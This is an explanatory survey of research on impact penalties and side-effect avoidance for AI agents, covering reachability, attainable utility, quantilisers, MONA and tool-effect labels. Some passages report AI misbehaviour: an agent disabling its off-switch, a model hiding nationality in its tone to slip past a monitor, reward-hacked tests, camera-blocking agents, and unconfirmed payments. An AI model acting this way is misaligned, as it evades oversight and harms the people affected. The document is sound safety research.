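The usual solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, so that the agent is penalized for a change only once. But this comparison misses delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase isn't broken yet, and by the time it falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both cases, and include the later differences in the penalty.

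### Measuring the change

One possible measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But after any irreversible action the answer is no, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $\rho(x; y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. Then

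$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'; y) - \rho(s; y),\, 0\big),$$

which is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $S$.

In the original vase example, the path through the vase had a return of 0.860 and the path around it 0.843, a difference of 0.017. Suppose a state consists of the positions of the robot and the box and whether the vase is intact, and the robot can undo any movement. Movement alone then incurs no penalty. Breaking the vase makes the half of the states in which it is intact unreachable, so $d_{RR}$ is 0.5. If the robot hits the vase on its seventh step, the discounted penalty is $0.99^7 \times 0.5\lambda \approx 0.47\lambda$. The robot therefore goes around the vase for any $\lambda$ above about 0.037. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the return of the direct path falls to 0.813.

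The formula penalizes breaking vases without anyone having to tell the robot that they matter, but it penalizes each further break less. Breaking the first vase loses half of all states, breaking the second loses half of the remainder, and so on, so the penalties are $0.5\lambda$, $0.25\lambda$ and $0.125\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a robot in a room where two vases are already broken would break a third to save two steps, since the penalty is 0.012 and the gain is 0.017. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but it gives the last vase the least weight, while the owner may well value it most.

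Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent is trained on

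$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, one of which requires an intact vase, and each is worth 0.9 if the robot waits. Breaking the vase reduces that one to zero. The penalty is then $0.9 / 2.7$, or a third of $\lambda$, and the robot goes around if $\lambda$ is above about 0.055. (Each ordinary step also costs about 1% of $\lambda$, because it brings the robot nearer to some goals and further from others.)

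Almost any random reward function is sensitive to a broken vase, so the designer doesn't have to choose goals that involve vases. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect in small grid worlds. Their explanation is that an action that greatly changes an agent's ability to achieve many arbitrary goals probably also changes its ability to achieve the goal people really have.

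The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This is meant to discourage an agent from resisting shutdown, since an agent can achieve more if it stays on. In one test, however, an agent using the version that compared only a single step disabled its off-switch. The switch would have ended the episode after two steps, so the agent could still have disabled it after waiting one step, and disabling it immediately hardly changed what the agent could achieve. With the test's discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward for staying on produced a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have produced a penalty of 250.

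### Results in a larger game

Grid worlds with a few dozen states are a weak test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. The reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those green cells.

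The single auxiliary reward came from a small network trained to compress what the agent saw while it moved at random. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
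| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

On the second and third tasks, where the levels hardly changed by themselves, an agent trained with a simpler penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than this one but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the levels did change by themselves, it mostly wandered and earned no reward.

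In further runs on the first task, the researchers varied $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a value of 0.1, the agent did the same work with about half the damage. Larger values reduced the damage further only because the agent did less. Side effects per unit of reward rose from 0.07 to 0.11 as the value increased from 0.1 to 1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

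These agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. When every episode took place on a new level, the best setting kept the full reward but reduced side effects by only about a fifth. So the method protects things its designers never described to the agent, as the classical argument requires, but the protection was partial even in a game and weaker on a wider range of levels.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

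Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that several of the remaining problems are fundamental. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a car that does nothing on a highway crashes. Some offsetting is also desirable. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could knock over a vase inside, it ought to close the door. Under the stepwise baseline, it has no reason to, because it was already penalized for the predicted breakage when it opened the door.

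Their most serious objection concerns what the penalty measures. They imagine an AI system running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction yields 10 kilograms of oxygen per batch and another yields 4 kilograms of poison. The penalty favours the poison. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens this bias until the plant shuts down, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the right answer. Attainable utility preservation could distinguish oxygen from poison if its auxiliary goals reflected what people value, but then somebody would have to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

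Better prediction can make this worse. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any action eventually changes many details, and an agent that could foresee all of them would be penalized for every action. A small enough $\lambda$ would let it act, but the penalty might then no longer deter it from real damage. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range of $\lambda$ may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers it gradually could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

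*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri) points out that an agent that learns its reachability or auxiliary values in the real world can do damage before the penalty works properly, while values learned in a simulation may be wrong outside it. An agent with a command line can't list the states of the internet or learn the value of a thousand goals on it, so attempts to use impact penalties with language models replace these quantities with something easier to compute. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had weaker models score each available action on several ethical dimensions, and penalised actions whose scores differed from those of a cautious alternative. This reduced ethical violations in a text game from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward. The scores depend on what language models already know about harm,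 so the method partly applies the hopeful view.

### Treating the reward as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat the reward it is given as evidence about what the designer wants. Under this method, inverse reward design, the agent considers many possible true rewards $r^*$ and asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward $\hat r$ if each were correct:

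$$P(r^* \mid \hat r) \propto P(\hat r \mid r^*)\, P(r^*).$$

The first factor on the right is high if an agent following $\hat r$ would have earned high reward under $r^*$ in the environments the designer had in mind.

Suppose the designer tested the box-moving robot only in rooms without vases. The designer would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about vases, so leaving vases out is no evidence of whether they cared. If the robot started with a 50% belief that breaking a vase carries a penalty of 0.2, its belief stays at 50%. The expected loss is 0.1, more than the 0.017 it would gain from the direct path, so it avoids the vase. Now suppose the test rooms were full of vases, and a designer who cared about them would have forgotten to include them in the reward only 5% of the time. The robot's belief falls to about 5% and the expected loss to 0.01, so it takes the direct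 path. The method makes an agent cautious about situations its designer hadn't considered, which is where an incomplete reward is least reliable.

The method has not scaled well. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, note that its inventors acknowledged it does not extend to large, complex settings. The robot also can't be unsure whether vases matter unless it considers a reward in which they do, so the method still needs a list of possible values, although nobody has to say which of them are real. A language model could plausibly supply the list.

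Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested that an agent can also infer preferences from the state in which it finds the world. If a vase is standing unbroken in a busy corridor, people have presumably been taking care to avoid it. The method relies on the expectation that the status quo reflects what people want, and that expectation is weaker in places that nobody has arranged.

### Choosing less than the best

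Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2015 to limit how hard an agent optimises. The designer starts with a trusted distribution $p(a)$ over actions, such as those a careful human worker might take. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by $p$. With $q = 1\%$, it picks from the best 1% of the careful worker's attempts, as judged by expected reward.

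The safety guarantee takes one line. Picking from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$, so

$$P(\text{harm under the quantiliser}) \le \frac{P(\text{harm under } p)}{q}.$$

If the trusted worker deletes a stranger's files once in 10,000 attempts, the quantiliser does so at most 1% of the time. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action might delete them every time. The inequality applies to every possible harm, so nobody has to know which harms are possible.

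A KL penalty limits only the average change, so in the *Catastrophic Goodhart* example an answer that appeared once in 100 million attempts could come to appear once in 10,000. With $q = 1\%$, the same answer could appear at most once in a million attempts.

The main weakness is that the same inequality also limits success. If a careful worker would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with $q$ = 1% solves it at most 1% of the time. Developers train their strongest agents on such problems, and reducing $q$ to solve more of them weakens the protection by the same factor. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks if the agent applies the rule separately at each step. With $q$ = 1%, two steps can make harm up to 10,000 times as likely. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over those plans. Neither quantilisers nor inverse reward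 design seems to have been seriously tested on language-model agents.

### Rewarding each step by itself

Training on outcomes reinforces an early harmful step if it helps the agent succeed later. *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, breaks this connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit the action at step $t$ not with all the rewards that follow it but only with

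$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as good plans.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a stranger's files at step 3, and this lets its tests pass at step 20. Ordinary training would make the deletion more likely. Under MONA, the deletion is rewarded only according to the overseer's rating at step 3. If the overseer rates it 0.3 and rates asking the owner 0.6, training favours asking, even if agents that ask finish fewer tasks. The overseer doesn't need to detect that the deletion was harmful, as long as it doesn't look like the better plan. But an overseer who thinks deleting old files is a sensible way to make room will reward it, so MONA can restore the omitted value only if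 the overseer's ratings reflect it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In one, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan using only the summary. They biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this. In a programming task, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, while the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

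MONA doesn't help when a single step both causes the harm and earns the reward. It also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals about nationality returned. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have recognised in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

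Approval from a fallible overseer may also make an agent less likely to do its intended task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they could block a camera and collect their reward twice. Agents given ordinary training did this in 91.5% of episodes, and those trained using MONA with perfect approval never did. With approval from a trained classifier, the best agent didn't cheat either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, at most 3,072 steps when the original experiment used about a million, so the result is only weak evidence about what a well-trained agent would do.

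### Teaching agents what their tools do

A language-model agent acts mostly through tools, such as commands that read a calendar or place an order. One approach that takes less work is therefore to label each tool by its effects and train the agent to be careful with tools whose effects it can't undo.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels. The label shows whether the tool only computes something, reads information, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. They count sending an email as irreversible because the recipient will have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, and a program checks whether it did.

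Qwen3-4B was trained on correct examples, without reinforcement learning. Before training, it took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks and solved 53% of the tasks. Afterwards, it took no such actions and solved over 99%. It was then tested in an online shop whose tools it had never seen, though the prompt stated the same rule about confirmation.

| Model | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
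|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 7 |
| First training set | 79% | 37 |
| Training set with misleading refusals removed | 83% | 24 |
| The same, with effect labels shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |

Training made the model better at the shop tasks but less careful with other people's money. When told to buy something, every trained version paid without asking first in roughly half or more of the 28 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask in response to the names of the office tools. Showing it the labels helped a little, but the drop from 24 to 19 was too small to be statistically reliable.

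The same thing happened in three other small models. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since one of them hardly used tools before training and so had few chances to do harm. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which completed 75% of the purchase tasks correctly before training and at most half afterwards. The experiment shows that training a restraint thoroughly in one setting can weaken a more general restraint the model already had. It doesn't involve reward, so it can't show that optimisation caused the loss.

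Developers can also put the labels in a program outside the model. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that checks each tool call against handwritten labels for whether and how the agent could reverse it, and blocks the risky ones before they run. The gate needs no training and does not change when the model does, but people have to label every new set of tools. Reversibility is also only a rough guide to harm. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's place in a fitness class used an easily reversed function, but the stranger would still lose the place if nobody reversed the cancellation in time.

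### Specific rules and general penalties

Penalizing specific violations is very effective at reducing those violations. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding a penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero with little loss of task success. On a harder benchmark that the model could rarely solve, a penalty for harm reduced harmful actions to about a sixth.

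A broader penalty covers more cases, but less reliably. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which can harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised this harm, the share of these risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Since the harmful share fell by almost half and the total by only about a tenth, the agents seem to have become more selective as well as less helpful. Telling agents which of their changes had broken another team's work also helped them find safer ways to do a favour, which suggests that some of the original harm came from ignorance.

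A specific rule covers only the kind of damage it was written for. A general penalty also covers damage that nobody foresaw, but it can't distinguish oxygen from poison without further information. For a language-model agent, the most promising source of that information is probably what models already know about people's objections. A developer could use specific penalties for the worst known harms and have a model judge the rest. However, training an agent against such a judge would still reward harms that the judge misses.

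Two other suggestions avoid converting harm into units of reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit how much task performance the agent may give up, which they call slack, and have it minimise side effects within that limit. In the vase example, a slack of 0.02 is enough for the detour. Their agent learns from feedback which effects people mind, so the method suits harms that people can tolerate a few times, but not disasters. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask a person. The agent would then ask about both the poison and the oxygen, and someone who knew the difference could answer. This requires an agent that stops to ask, a habit that Qwen3-4B partly lost in the shop.

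### Testing for harms nobody listed

None of these results shows that an agent trained to avoid some harms will also avoid others that nobody mentioned. The shop had new tools, but its prompt stated the rule, and Shen's unfamiliar workflow also came with stated rules.

A suitable test would train an agent with penalties for several kinds of harm and keep other kinds out of training. The omitted harms should differ from the penalised ones in what people lose, not just in the names of the tools. If training penalised deleting and overwriting files, the test might give the agent chances to use up a shared budget, reveal a private message or wake an engineer at night. In each case, the harmful action should make success more likely, a harmless route should exist, and no instruction should mention the harm. Each case also needs a version in which the same action harms nobody, such as spending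 a budget that belongs to the agent's own task.

The comparison needs three versions of the model: the original, one trained on task reward alone, and one trained with the penalties. Suppose the original causes the new harms in 20% of cases and the version trained on task reward alone causes them in 50%. If the version trained with the penalties also causes them in 20%, the penalties have preserved the model's earlier restraint without extending it. A rate of 5% would show that the penalties had made the model more restrained about the new harms too, provided that it still acted freely in the harmless twins. If it avoided the action there as well, it would only have learned to act less in general, like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving.

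The test would need many cases, since even no harm in 300 attempts would only put the true rate below about 1%. Some cases should give the agent good reason to think that nobody will check. The researchers should also increase the agent's benefit from each harm in stages. If the agent causes the harm as soon as the benefit exceeds the penalty it received in training, it has only learned to weigh the benefit against that penalty.
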